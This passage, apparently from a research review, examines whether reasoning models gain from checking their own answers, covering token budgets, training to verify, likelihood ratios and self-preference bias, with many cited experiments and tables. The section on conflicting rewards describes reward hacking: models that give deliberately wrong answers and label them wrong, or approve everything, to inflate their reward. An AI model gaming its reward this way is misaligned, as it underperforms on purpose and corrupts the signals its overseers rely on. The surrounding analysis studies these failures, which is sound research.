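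On the 24 Game, 54% of these traces ended in a wrong answer and 34% ran out of tokens, while on ZebraLogic 67% ran out of tokens. The model usually kept working after it reached a correct solution. About 71% of these failed traces repeated a check after that point, and 67% contained a new faulty derivation. The model wrongly rejected a standing correct solution in under 1% of cases, so false checks were not the main reason for the failures.

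On ZebraLogic, about 30% of traces failed. Of those, 17.3% had contained a correct solution at some point, and 67% of that group ran out of tokens. These last traces make up roughly 3.5% of all traces. If the model had stopped in time in all of them, its accuracy would have risen from about 70% to about 74%. This is an upper limit, because a real stopping rule would have to work without the correct answers.

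Here, the model missed a right answer because it kept writing. But it had already completed the derivation, so the extra text displaced only the statement of the answer. A program could fix this without removing checks, by reserving some tokens for the answer and forcing the model to give the best solution it has when the budget is nearly gone.

### Review and failed branches

Traces with more checking tend to be less accurate in many models. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) collected 16 traces per question from ten models on competition mathematics and GPQA-Diamond science questions. A language model labeled each chunk of text as progress or review. The review ratio is the share of characters in review chunks, which include restating and rewinding as well as checking. Among traces on the same question, a lower review ratio went with higher accuracy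 in most models, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern on mathematics.

A second measure predicted accuracy better. Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a graph and mark the steps in abandoned attempts:

failed-step fraction = failed steps / all steps

Traces with a lower fraction were more accurate in all ten models and on both sets of questions. When the researchers generated 64 traces per problem on AIME 2025 and kept the one with the lowest fraction, accuracy was roughly 5 to 13 points higher than with a random choice. Choosing by review ratio helped less. The researchers present this selection as causal evidence, but choosing among finished traces doesn't change what happened in any of them. A struggling model will produce more failed attempts and more review, even if neither does any harm.

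Their second experiment does change the trace. They took 240 traces that had ended in a wrong answer, cut each one off after a failed branch, and had the model continue from that point eight times. They then repeated this with the branch replaced by a short summary, and again with the branch removed.

| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch summarized | Branch removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
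| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first failed branch | 28.1% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last failed branch | 16.5% | 25.2% | 27.3% |

Removing the failed branch raised accuracy by about 8 to 14 points. The continuations had no token limit, so the gain can't have come from freeing up tokens. Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed attempt biases what the model writes next, even after the model has backtracked.

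Some of the gain may come from going back to an earlier point. All these traces ended in failure, so removing almost any late stretch lets the model try again from a point before it went wrong. Removing a successful stretch of the same length would have shown how much of the gain this explains. The failed branches also contained derivations, so the experiment is evidence that bad text can do harm when the budget is unlimited, but not that checks in particular do harm.

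### Loops

Looping is the extreme case, in which a model repeats the same text until its budget runs out. Liu and colleagues saw it begin with affirming reflections, where each repetition made the opening word of the next one more likely. Long and colleagues accidentally caused a similar cycle when their suppression message was too weak, because the model kept trying to restart the check.

Once a model is in such a loop, its checks use up the rest of the budget. But verbatim loops were very rare in the traces from Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues applied a rule from *Wait, wait, wait... why do reasoning models loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2026). The rule counts a trace as looping if some run of 30 tokens recurs at least 20 times, and it flagged 3 of 11,718 traces. Loops may be more common in smaller models or with larger budgets, and the rule misses loops in which the wording changes. Breaking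 a loop also doesn't guarantee a solution, since the model may have started repeating itself after failing to find another approach.

### More solutions or more checks?

The same choice arises when a model attempts a problem several times. The tokens can go to more attempts, with the most common answer winning, or to fewer attempts and separate checks of each. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two at equal cost. If a check takes λ times as many tokens as a solution, then S solutions with V checks each cost

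C = S(1 + λV)

where C is measured in solutions. Their trained checker could write twice as much as the solver, so λ = 2. A budget of 72 would then buy any of the following.

| Solutions | Checks per solution | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 72 | 0 | 72 |
| 24 | 1 | 24 × 3 = 72 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 × 9 = 72 |

Suppose the model gets a problem right in 40% of attempts and gives its most common wrong answer in 20%. With 72 attempts, the right answer wins by about 29 votes to 14, so checks add nothing. On a harder problem, the model might be right in 10% of attempts and give the same wrong answer in 30%. The right answer then loses by about 7 votes to 22, and more attempts won't help. With 24 attempts, there is a 92% chance that at least one is right, but checking each attempt once may not be enough to identify it. With 8 attempts and 4 checks each, the checks are more reliable, but the chance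 that at least one attempt is right falls to 57%.

In experiments with Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, voting did better than checking on small budgets. Checking needed 8 times as much computation to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. With the reasoning model QwQ-32B on AIME 2025, checking needed 4 times as much computation to match voting and 16 times as much for a 2.5% improvement. Checking helped most on hard problems. On AIME 2024, it nearly doubled Llama's accuracy but took 256 times the computation.

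Singhi and colleagues also estimated how the best split between solutions and checks changes as the budget C grows, using Llama on MATH. The best number of solutions grew in proportion to C^0.57, and the best number of checks per solution in proportion to C^0.39. If the best split at one budget were 8 solutions with 4 checks each, the best split at 16 times that budget would be about 39 solutions with 12 checks each.

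They summarize this as scaling solutions faster than checks, meaning that the number of checks per solution grows more slowly than the number of solutions. The total number of checks still grows, because every additional solution needs its own. In the example, it rises from 32 to about 470, and checking takes 96% of the tokens instead of 89%. Spending a large share of tokens on checking can therefore be the best use of a large budget.

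On a small budget, by contrast, checks do crowd out solving in this setting, because using the same tokens for more attempts would solve more problems. This is the best evidence for any version of the budget claim. It doesn't carry over directly to a single trace, because checking an intermediate result can change the rest of the derivation, and skipping that check doesn't produce an independent second attempt.

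### How far the budget claim holds

Within a single trace, the evidence is mostly against the claim that checking crowds out problem-solving. Removing checks from traces on competition mathematics saved tokens, but no method of removing them reliably led models to solve more of the hard problems, and removing them indiscriminately led models to solve fewer. Under the much tighter limits on ARBOR's puzzles, wrong turns used far more of the budget than repeated checks did. The claim holds when a model gets stuck in a loop, and for some solutions that it reached but never gave as its answer. In neither case does a check displace a first derivation that was going well.

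The effect of needless first checks on the hardest problems remains untested, but a simple experiment could put an upper limit on it. Researchers could choose a token budget at which about half the traces run out, measure the share of tokens spent on checks before the first candidate answer, and let the traces that ran out continue with that many extra tokens. If checks take up 10% of an 8,000-token budget, for example, the model would get another 800 tokens. That is as much room as removing the checks would have freed, but the model keeps any corrections that came from them. If few of these traces then reach a right answer, checks can't have been crowding out many solutions.

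## Does training a model to check make it a worse solver?

To find out whether learning to check makes a model a worse solver, researchers have to train copies of one model in different ways and compare how well they solve problems. Removing checks from a finished model's traces can't show whether the training had this effect.

There are two main ways to teach a model to check. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written traces, including any checks in them, whether or not those checks catch anything. In reinforcement learning, it can earn a reward for correctly judging whether an answer is right.

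### The early case for checking

The view that checking helps a model learn to solve problems is based in large part on an experiment by Gandhi and colleagues in early 2025. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with the same reinforcement learning on the number game Countdown. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Even before training, Qwen verified results, backtracked from failing approaches, set subgoals and worked backward from the target more often than Llama did.

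To test whether these behaviors explained the difference, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown traces that displayed them, and fine-tuned Llama on those traces before reinforcement learning. Llama then did as well as Qwen. When the traces were padded with filler instead, Llama stayed at 30–35%, so length alone didn't help. Traces with wrong solutions worked as well as traces with right ones. In another test, Llama also caught up after extra training on mathematical web pages rich in these behaviors, but not after training on pages that mostly lacked them.

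This is good evidence that a model benefits from knowing how to search before reinforcement learning begins, but it doesn't isolate the effect of checking, because all five sets of traces with chosen behaviors included backtracking. Countdown also favors checking, because players solve it by testing combinations.

Later studies attribute less of the gain from training to checking. Kou and colleagues found large gains in training runs where the word "wait" stayed nearly absent, although a model can check without using that word. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model's first candidate answers rose by 7.7 percentage points, while the text after those answers added only 0.1 points. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3.

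*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* suggests that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use behaviors it already has. The researchers had a base model write the text and compared its next token with the one its trained version would have chosen. Where the two differed, they pushed the base model's hidden states toward the kind of step the trained version was taking. This steering closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and trained versions for models trained by reinforcement learning, but only about 11% for models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces.

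The researchers conclude that imitation teaches models new behaviors, but acknowledge that their method may simply work less well on those models. If they are right, a model is more likely to pick up an unsuitable checking habit from imitation than from reinforcement learning.

### Imitating traces with more reflection

Kang and colleagues tested whether training a model to imitate more reflection does any harm. They collected correct traces in which the right answer appeared as a candidate more than six times. They made six training sets by cutting each trace at its first candidate answer, its second, and so on to its sixth. The model that had written the trace then added a final answer after each cut, so no example ended abruptly.

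Each training set contained 28 million tokens. Traces cut at the first candidate are shorter, so that set covered 6,754 questions, while the set cut at the sixth covered 3,405. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each training set and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Source of the traces | Total gain, sixth cut over first | Gain from better first candidates | Gain from later text |
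| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.05 points | 3.75 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.8 points | 2.65 | 1.15 |

The models trained on the most reflection reached more correct first candidates, whereas they should have reached fewer if training on heavily checked traces made models worse solvers. With Qwen3-8B's traces, they also took no longer to reach a first candidate, although they wrote 5,636 more tokens afterwards. Training examples averaged about 4,100 tokens in the set cut at the first candidate and 8,200 in the set cut at the sixth. The more reflective set therefore contained only about half as much text leading to a first answer, yet the models trained on it gave better first answers.

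Kang and colleagues suggest that the later passes show a model other ways to solve the same problem. This is plausible, because text that looks like checking often contains a new derivation. *S²R* (2025), which presents a method for teaching self-correction, reports that most of the language models told to verify an answer without re-solving the problem tended to solve it again anyway. The benefit may therefore come from the extra derivations rather than from checking.

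Repetition could also explain the gain. A trace cut at the sixth candidate goes over the same key results several times, so a model may learn them more thoroughly without seeing any new method. The choice of traces may matter too, because Qwen3-8B states more candidates on easy problems, and requiring more than six right ones probably favored easy questions. If the models learned little from the additional easy questions in the first set, almost any other use of those tokens would have looked good. Replacing the later passes with a plain repeat of the first solution, or with a solution by another method, would help separate these explanations.

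In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues varied the proportion of training traces that corrected a wrong candidate from 0% to 100%. They used about 6,000 problems, each with one corrective trace and another in which every candidate was right. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.1% at both extremes, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 26.9% with no corrective traces and 26.6% with only corrective ones. In every version, the models followed a wrong candidate with a right one only about 4–6% of the time. Training on corrections therefore didn't make the models worse at solving problems, but it didn't teach them to correct themselves either.

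### Traces that jump between ideas

Some habits in training traces seem harmful. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) collected correct traces from DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b for the same roughly 500,000 mathematics problems. They fine-tuned four base models on each collection and tested them on five sets of competition problems.

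| Base model | Trained on R1's traces | Trained on gpt-oss's traces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

A language model sorted the steps of 100 traces from R1 and 100 from gpt-oss into four types. A "propose" step introduces a new idea, a "deduce" step develops the current one, a "verify" step checks it and a "backtrack" step abandons it. R1's traces contained more proposing (33.3% against 22.5%) and less deducing (62.0% against 74.6%). R1 also followed one proposal with another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss, and models trained on R1's traces picked up this pattern.

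Li, Xi and colleagues then filtered R1's traces by how many steps contained words such as "perhaps" and "alternatively". Qwen3-8B's average rose from 57.4% to 59.6% after training on the half with the fewest such steps, and fell to 56.2% after training on the half with the most. Removing the longest 20% of traces lowered the average to 54.5%, so length was not the problem.

These results provide little evidence about checking. Verifying and backtracking together made up less than 5% of the steps in R1's traces and about 3% in gpt-oss's. The true share of checking is probably higher, because the labeler saw only one earlier step and could easily have counted recalculation as deduction. R1 had more of these steps per trace, roughly 12 against 3, and models trained on its traces were weaker solvers. But the two collections differ in many other ways, and the filter selected for changes of idea,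 not for checks.

The results are also compatible with those of Kang and colleagues. Returning to a problem after solving it may give a model a second complete solution, whereas jumping between unfinished ideas gives it none.

### Rewarding correct verdicts

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether learning to check well harms solving, in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained two copies of each of three Qwen2.5 models for 1,000 steps on the same set of mathematics problems. One copy was rewarded for solving a problem, while the other was trained only to check.

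1. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program marks them right or wrong.
2. The researchers discard problems on which every solution was wrong, then choose equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.
3. The model reads a problem with one of its own solutions and judges whether the solution is correct.
4. It earns a reward if its verdict matches the program's mark. It gets no reward for solving the problem.

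Both copies then solved problems from six test sets in the ordinary way.

| Model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to check | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

On average, the models trained to check solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, and their solutions were much shorter. But the largest model's results varied by benchmark. The copy trained to check was less accurate than the copy trained to solve on AIME 2025 (11.7% against 18.1%) and AMC (59.7% against 65.3%), but more accurate on MATH-500 (74.7% against 70.9%).

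The copies trained to solve may also have been a weak comparison. On MATH-500, the 3B and 7B copies scored 59.6% and 70.9%, while Han and colleagues measured 66.6% and 75.6% for the same two models without further training. The test settings differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that training on solving helped little on this test set. The 3B and 7B models trained to check scored 65.6% and 74.7%, so that training may have preserved their original ability more than improved it. Training to check did raise the 1.5B model's MATH-500 score slightly, from 52.2% to 55.2%, when Chen and colleagues took its most common answer from several attempts.

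Training on verdicts could help a model solve problems because judging a solution often involves working through the problem again. Verification-first prompting, in which a model tests a proposed answer before solving, seems to help for a similar reason.

Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter solutions to better-timed checks. They gave the 7B models partial solutions containing planted mistakes, and the copy trained to check recovered from them more often than the copy trained to solve or the original model. But they didn't count checks in the ordinary solutions. A simpler explanation for the difference in length is that only the copy trained to solve had any incentive to write longer solutions.

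Learning to solve did not reliably teach the models to check. Chen and colleagues asked them to judge solutions written by a different model. Training on solving lowered the 3B model's accuracy on this task from 59.8% to 55.2%, while training on checking raised it to 65.7%. The 7B model did almost equally well after either kind of training, with 68.8% after training on solving and 69.5% after training on checking.

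Other researchers reward solving and checking in the same training run, which *FABSVer* (2026) describes as the typical way to teach self-verification. An early example is *Trust, But Verify* (2025). In *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* (2025), Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B this way. They report better accuracy on mathematics, with a further gain when the models check their own answers at test time. *V₁* (2026) describes a similar result for programming, where a model that also learned to compare pairs of solutions did better on its first attempts than one trained with reinforcement learning on solving alone.

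### When the two rewards conflict

Rewarding verdicts can also damage a solver badly, as an experiment by Han and colleagues shows. Their models write an answer, then a critique ending in T (correct) or F (incorrect), and then a revised answer if the verdict is F. After some fine-tuning on examples of this format, the first stage of reinforcement learning uses the reward

reward = 0.1 × format + β × (first answer is right) + γ × (verdict is right)

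where each term in parentheses is 1 if true and 0 if false. They tried three settings of β and γ on Qwen2.5-3B.

| β, for a right answer | γ, for a right verdict | Average accuracy on five mathematics sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 27.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 26.0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 13.1% |

The fine-tuned model averaged 23.4% on the same problems before this stage. Training that rewarded verdicts twice as much as answers therefore cut its solving score by almost half.

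Han and colleagues suggest that too much weight on self-evaluation distracts the model from accurate reasoning. The reward formula points to a more specific possibility. Suppose a model can't tell when it is right, so it always gives the verdict F. If its answers are right with probability p, its expected reward apart from format is

βp + γ(1 − p) = γ + (β − γ)p

With β = 0.5 and γ = 1, this is 1 − 0.5p, which is highest when every answer is wrong, so the model can increase its reward by giving wrong answers and correctly labeling them wrong. With equal weights, solving more problems doesn't change the reward, and with β = 1 and γ = 0.5, it increases the reward. This matches the order of the results in the table. A model whose verdicts are always right would receive γ + βp, so solving more problems would increase its reward under any of these settings. The danger is therefore greatest while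 the model is still poor at judging its answers.

*V₁* describes a similar failure in joint training, in which the model produces obviously wrong solutions and gets a high reward for scoring them near zero. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports the opposite failure, in which the model's own verdicts determine the reward for its answers, so it can raise its reward by approving nearly everything. Poor answers then receive as much reward as good ones, and training no longer pushes the model to improve. Without measures to stabilize training, this kind of self-verification can reduce performance on the task.

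The timing of the rewards may also matter. Chen and colleagues compared training on solving alone with two ways of adding training on checking. The mixed version trained on both in every step, while the alternating version switched between periods of each.

| Model | Solving only | Mixed | Alternating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.1% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 28.5% | 29.4% |
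| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 37.2% | 40.3% |

Mixing lowered the average only for the 7B model, mostly because its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 18.1% to 9.8%. That set has only 30 problems, so this is weak evidence that the two kinds of training interfere. Alternating did better than mixing for all three models, but by less than 2 points for the two smaller ones.

Han and colleagues also separate their training into stages because they expect the learning signals to interfere. The first stage rewards first answers and verdicts, and leaves the revised answer out of the training update. The second adds a reward for useful revisions. Training in two stages worked better than a single mixed stage on all three models they tested. However, the mixed version rewarded only the final answer, so the advantage could come from the more detailed rewards rather than the separation.

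Their fine-tuning results also show that imitation can lower accuracy. Before any reinforcement learning, learning the answer–critique–revision format lowered average accuracy over eight test sets from 43.6% to 39.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 34.1% to 26.5% for Qwen2.5-3B, but raised it from 24.7% to 29.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. The critiques may not have caused the drops, because the format and the solutions were also new to the models. After both stages of reinforcement learning, all three models scored 0.7 to 2.6 points higher than copies trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

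### Checking well and checking often

Learning to check well does not seem to make a model a worse solver if right answers earn enough reward and a reliable outside source grades the model's verdicts. Under those conditions, Chen and colleagues' models solved about as many problems on average as copies trained only to solve, and alternating training between the two skills gave slightly better results. The serious losses came from rewards that a model could earn without solving anything, so they are a reason to design the reward carefully rather than to avoid teaching models to check.

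Training on traces that merely contain many checks doesn't favor checks that work. Even so, in the best experiment, Kang and colleagues found that models gave better first answers after training on more reflection. This is evidence against the claim that such traces weaken a solver, but it can't show that the checks themselves helped, because the same text also contained repeated and alternative solutions.

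All the models in these comparisons had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and nearly all the tests were in mathematics, where a program can mark answers. The effect could differ in larger models, or on tasks where nobody can reliably mark the verdicts.

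## How much more reliable is an answer the model has checked?

How much a passed check raises confidence in an answer depends mostly on how often the check passes wrong answers. Suppose 70% of a model's first answers are right, and its check passes 98% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 686 right ones and 210 wrong ones would pass, so about 77% of the answers that pass would be right.

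| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the check | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Passed | 686 | 210 | 77% |
| Failed | 14 | 90 | 13% |

A pass raises confidence only from 70% to about 77%, because most of the wrong answers pass too. If the check passed 20% of wrong answers, only 60 would get through, and confidence after a pass would reach about 92%. Both figures follow from one rule:

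odds after a pass = odds before × (share of right answers that pass / share of wrong answers that pass)

"Odds" here means the odds that the answer is right. The fraction in parentheses is the likelihood ratio, which is 1.4 for the weak check and 4.9 for the strong one.

A second weak check raises confidence to about 82% if it is independent, meaning that a wrong answer that passed the first check is no more likely than any other wrong answer to pass the second. Five such checks would match the strong one. If the second check repeats the first one's mistakes, it passes the same 210 wrong answers and confidence stays at 77%. If it passes 90% of the wrong answers that survived the first, confidence rises only to 78%.

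Real checkers differ in whether they are more likely to accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, reports that one language model used as a verifier on MATH-500 accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. The table applies these rates to answers that are right 70% of the time.

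| Checker | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak check in the example | 98% | 70% | 77% | 13% |
| Strong check in the example | 98% | 20% | 92% | 6% |
| Language model on MATH-500 | 83.8% | 33.6% | 85% | 36% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 60.8% | 2.0% | 99% | 48% |

An answer that AceMath-7B-RM accepts seems almost certain to be right, while one it rejects is about as likely to be right as wrong. But the wrong answers in its test were right answers that someone had deliberately corrupted, and the mistakes a model makes naturally may be harder to spot.

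### When a weak checker is enough

The same two error rates determine whether it helps to check every step of a solution. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, prove this for a simplified kind of reasoning. A problem takes n steps, and the model proposes a right step with probability μ. It then checks the step, accepting a wrong one with probability e₊ and rejecting a right one with probability e₋. After a rejection it tries again from the same point, but once it accepts a wrong step it can no longer reach the right answer. Without checks, its accuracy is μⁿ. With checks and unlimited retries, it is

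accuracy = [μ(1 − e₋) / (μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊)]ⁿ

Checking improves accuracy exactly when e₋ + e₊ is less than 1.

The expression in square brackets is the share of accepted steps that are right. For a single step with μ = 0.7, e₋ = 0.02 and e₊ = 0.70, it gives the same 77% as before. The condition is also equivalent to a likelihood ratio above 1, so any check that rejects wrong steps more often than right ones improves accuracy, even if the difference is small. A check that accepts everything has e₋ = 0 and e₊ = 1, which add up to 1, so it doesn't change accuracy. The same is true of a coin flip.

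Small improvements also compound over many steps. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right 95% of the time, it gets the whole solution right 60% of the time without checks. The weak check from the example would raise that to 69%, and the strong check to 90%.

Retries use tokens, though. The expected number of attempted steps is n / (μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊), which is 10.6 for the ten-step problem with the strong check. If that check rejected 60% of right steps instead of 2%, the model would need about 26 attempts, and its accuracy would be 77% instead of 90%. On a limited budget, a checker that often rejects right steps could use up the tokens needed for the derivation. The theorem also assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. If a rejection suggests that the model can't do the step, e₋ has to be lower for checking to help.

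To test the theory, Yu, Xia and colleagues trained very small models, with 1 million to 16 million parameters, to multiply whole numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles. Retrying rejected steps made the two larger model sizes more accurate on hard problems. Going back several steps helped in Sudoku but not in multiplication. A wrong number in Sudoku eventually visibly breaks a rule, but the model can find an error in a running product only by recalculating everything before it.

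After reinforcement learning, the multiplication models rejected fewer correct steps but accepted more wrong ones. Yu, Xia and colleagues suggest that false rejections do more harm during training because they use up the token budget. If large reasoning models learn the same bias, training may make them check more often while making each passed check weaker evidence of correctness. The theorem assumes that every rejection leads to a retry, so it doesn't cover written checks that don't affect what the model does next.

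### Errors that self-checks miss

A check can catch an error only if the model makes that check. Li, Wang and colleagues used ARBOR on Qwen3-8B's puzzle traces to follow up each deduction that the model's earlier results did not support.

| What happened to the unsupported deduction | ZebraLogic | 24 Game | PlanBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model never checked it | 59.1% | 44.2% | 40.0% |
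| The first later check caught it | 4.7% | 24.1% | 30.8% |
| The first later check passed it | 36.2% | 31.7% | 29.1% |
| Share passed, among those checked | 89% | 57% | 49% |

The first check caught fewer than a third of these errors on every task. On ZebraLogic, the checks passed 89% of the errors they tested, which is worse than the weak check in the example. After a check wrongly passed a result, the model later flagged it in only 3.1% of cases on ZebraLogic and 7.3% on PlanBench. Some of those results may never have been checked again, but the figures give little support to the idea that the model will find its errors if it keeps checking.

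Lee and colleagues found with ReasoningFlow that most uncaught errors do no harm, and ARBOR's data support this. Only 6% to 14% of unsupported deductions, depending on the task, lay on the path to the final answer. But on the 24 Game, 65% of wrong answers depended on at least one unsupported deduction, compared with 1% of right answers. Checks are therefore most useful on the steps that the answer depends on, which a reader can find by working backward from the answer.

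Some wrong traces contain no faulty calculation for a check to find. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) gave GSM8K word problems to LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an older and much weaker model, and used algebra software to test every equation the model wrote. The software found a false equation in only 32.9% of the failed traces.

| What went wrong | Share of failures |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong plan, with correct arithmetic | 23.8% |
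| Misread the question and solved a different problem | 23.7% |
| Calculation error within a good plan | 12.7% |
| Never worked out a result it needed | 10.7% |
| Set up an equation and never solved it | 8.8% |
| Unclear | 8.2% |
| Never engaged with the question | 6.8% |
| Text broke off | 5.2% |

The problem about Janet's ducks shows how this happens. The correct answer is (16 − 3 − 4) × $2 = $18, but the model wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. Every equation is true but the plan is wrong, so rechecking the arithmetic would confirm $82 every time. An automatic detector based on the trace's internal consistency flagged only 12% of the traces with a wrong plan, while mistakenly flagging 18.3% of the correct traces.

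LLaMA-2-7B-chat solved only 28% of the test problems, so the proportions may be quite different for a current reasoning model. A reasoning model can also go back to the question, as DeepSeek-R1 often does, instead of testing only its equations. But any model can still miss this kind of error, because its steps can all agree with each other even when it is solving the wrong problem.

### Checking by the same model, a relative or a stranger

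A model that misreads a question once may well misread it again when it checks. To see whether another model does better, Lu and colleagues had models judge their own solutions, solutions from other models in the same family, and solutions from different families. The full study covered 37 models and nine tasks. Their measure is

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

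In the example at the start, the weak check has a gain of about 7 points and the strong check about 22. The measure predicted the benefit well when Lu and colleagues let a solver make up to ten attempts, stopping when the checker accepted an answer.

On average, models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model in another family check them. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of the wrong answers produced by themselves or by other models in their own family. Training to reason raised the solving accuracy of Qwen2.5 by 8.2% and of Qwen3 by 35.4%, but it also made models in both families more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

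Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check while solving, so another round adds little. Part of the pattern is probably also due to stronger solvers leaving fewer errors to catch. The strong check from the example adds 22 points for a solver that is right 70% of the time but only 4 points for one that is right 95% of the time. A strong model therefore has less to gain from checking its own answers than from checking another, weaker model's, even if it judges both equally well.

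Still, *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that models favor their own mistakes. The study tested six open models that answer questions about medical images. When the models checked their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones, almost exactly the rate in the weak example. Every model then judged the same wrong answers from all six models without knowing which had written them. Jin and colleagues adjusted for each checker's leniency and the plausibility of each model's errors, and found that the odds of a model accepting an error were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when the error was its own. A model that would accept 60% of comparable errors from others would therefore accept 78% to 93% of its own.

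When these models solved the problem again without seeing their first answer, they made the same error or a compatible one in 79.0% of cases, so the second attempt was not an independent check. When Jin and colleagues fed the verdicts back to the models for five rounds, only 1.5% to 5.9% of initially wrong answers ended up right. These are small models working on images, where a model may be unable to see what it missed, so the rates may not apply to mathematics.

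Text models have a similar weakness. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how often models correct an error in their own output with how often they correct the same kind of error from an outside source. The shortfall for their own errors, which the paper calls a blind spot, averaged 64.5% and was 41.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Adding "Wait" after the error prompted many more corrections, so the models were often able to correct the error but didn't do so without the prompt. Reasoning models, which tend to begin with such a word after an error of their own, may have a smaller blind spot.

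In the cleanest comparison, only the checker varies. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had small open models answer each question four times in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*. When the answers disagreed, a checker examined them, and a fixed rule either chose one or kept the most common answer. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with always taking the most common answer.

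| Who checked | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench (Indian engineering entrance problems) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A stronger, separate model | +5.0 points | +5.9 | +3.5 |
| The solver itself | −3.3 | −2.3 | −2.2 |

The stronger checker corrected 148 wrong answers and made 4 right ones wrong. It had also helped to vet the altered problems in the test, but the gains were similar on the original problems alone (3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points). The format of the check mattered less. Agrawal and colleagues designed a structured form that required the checker to quote the facts each solution relied on, but the same checker did better on all three sets when it could reason freely. Because the separate checker was both stronger and different, the experiment can't show how much each property contributed.

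Agrawal and colleagues also work out that a check should overrule a vote only if its likelihood ratio exceeds the odds that the majority answer is right divided by the odds that its rival is right. Suppose an answer with three of four votes is right 80% of the time, and an answer with one vote is right 10%. The odds are 4 and 1/9, so a check in favor of the lone answer needs a likelihood ratio above 36. Both checks in the opening example fall far below that. A self-check with a low likelihood ratio will therefore do more harm than good if it can overturn a clear majority.

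Adding more checkers also has limited benefit. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) cites evidence that language models on a panel make correlated errors because they share training material and respond to the same features of style. A standard formula for the effective number of independent checkers is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of checkers and r is the correlation between any two. Ten checkers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two independent ones.

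### Which checks add independent evidence

A check adds evidence if it could expose a mistake that the original derivation would miss. In the remainder problem, the answer is 8, the smallest number that leaves remainder 2 on division by 3 and remainder 3 on division by 5. A model that answers 23 can substitute it into both conditions and find that it satisfies them, but repeating this check will never test whether 23 is the smallest such number. Going through the numbers that leave remainder 3 on division by 5 in order (3, 8, 13 and so on) would reveal the mistake, because 8 also meets the first condition.

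| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it is likely to share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model rereads its own steps | Slips in calculation | Wrong plan, misread question, missing knowledge |
| The model solves the problem again by the same method | Random slips | Whatever made the first attempt go wrong |
| The model uses another method | Slips and faults in the first method | Misread question, missing knowledge |
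| A model from another family checks the answer | Mistakes particular to the first model | Mistakes common to both models' training |
| A program does the calculation or tests every case | Errors in calculation, missed cases | A misreading built into the program |
| A proof checker verifies a formal proof | Any gap in the logic | A formal statement that doesn't match the question |

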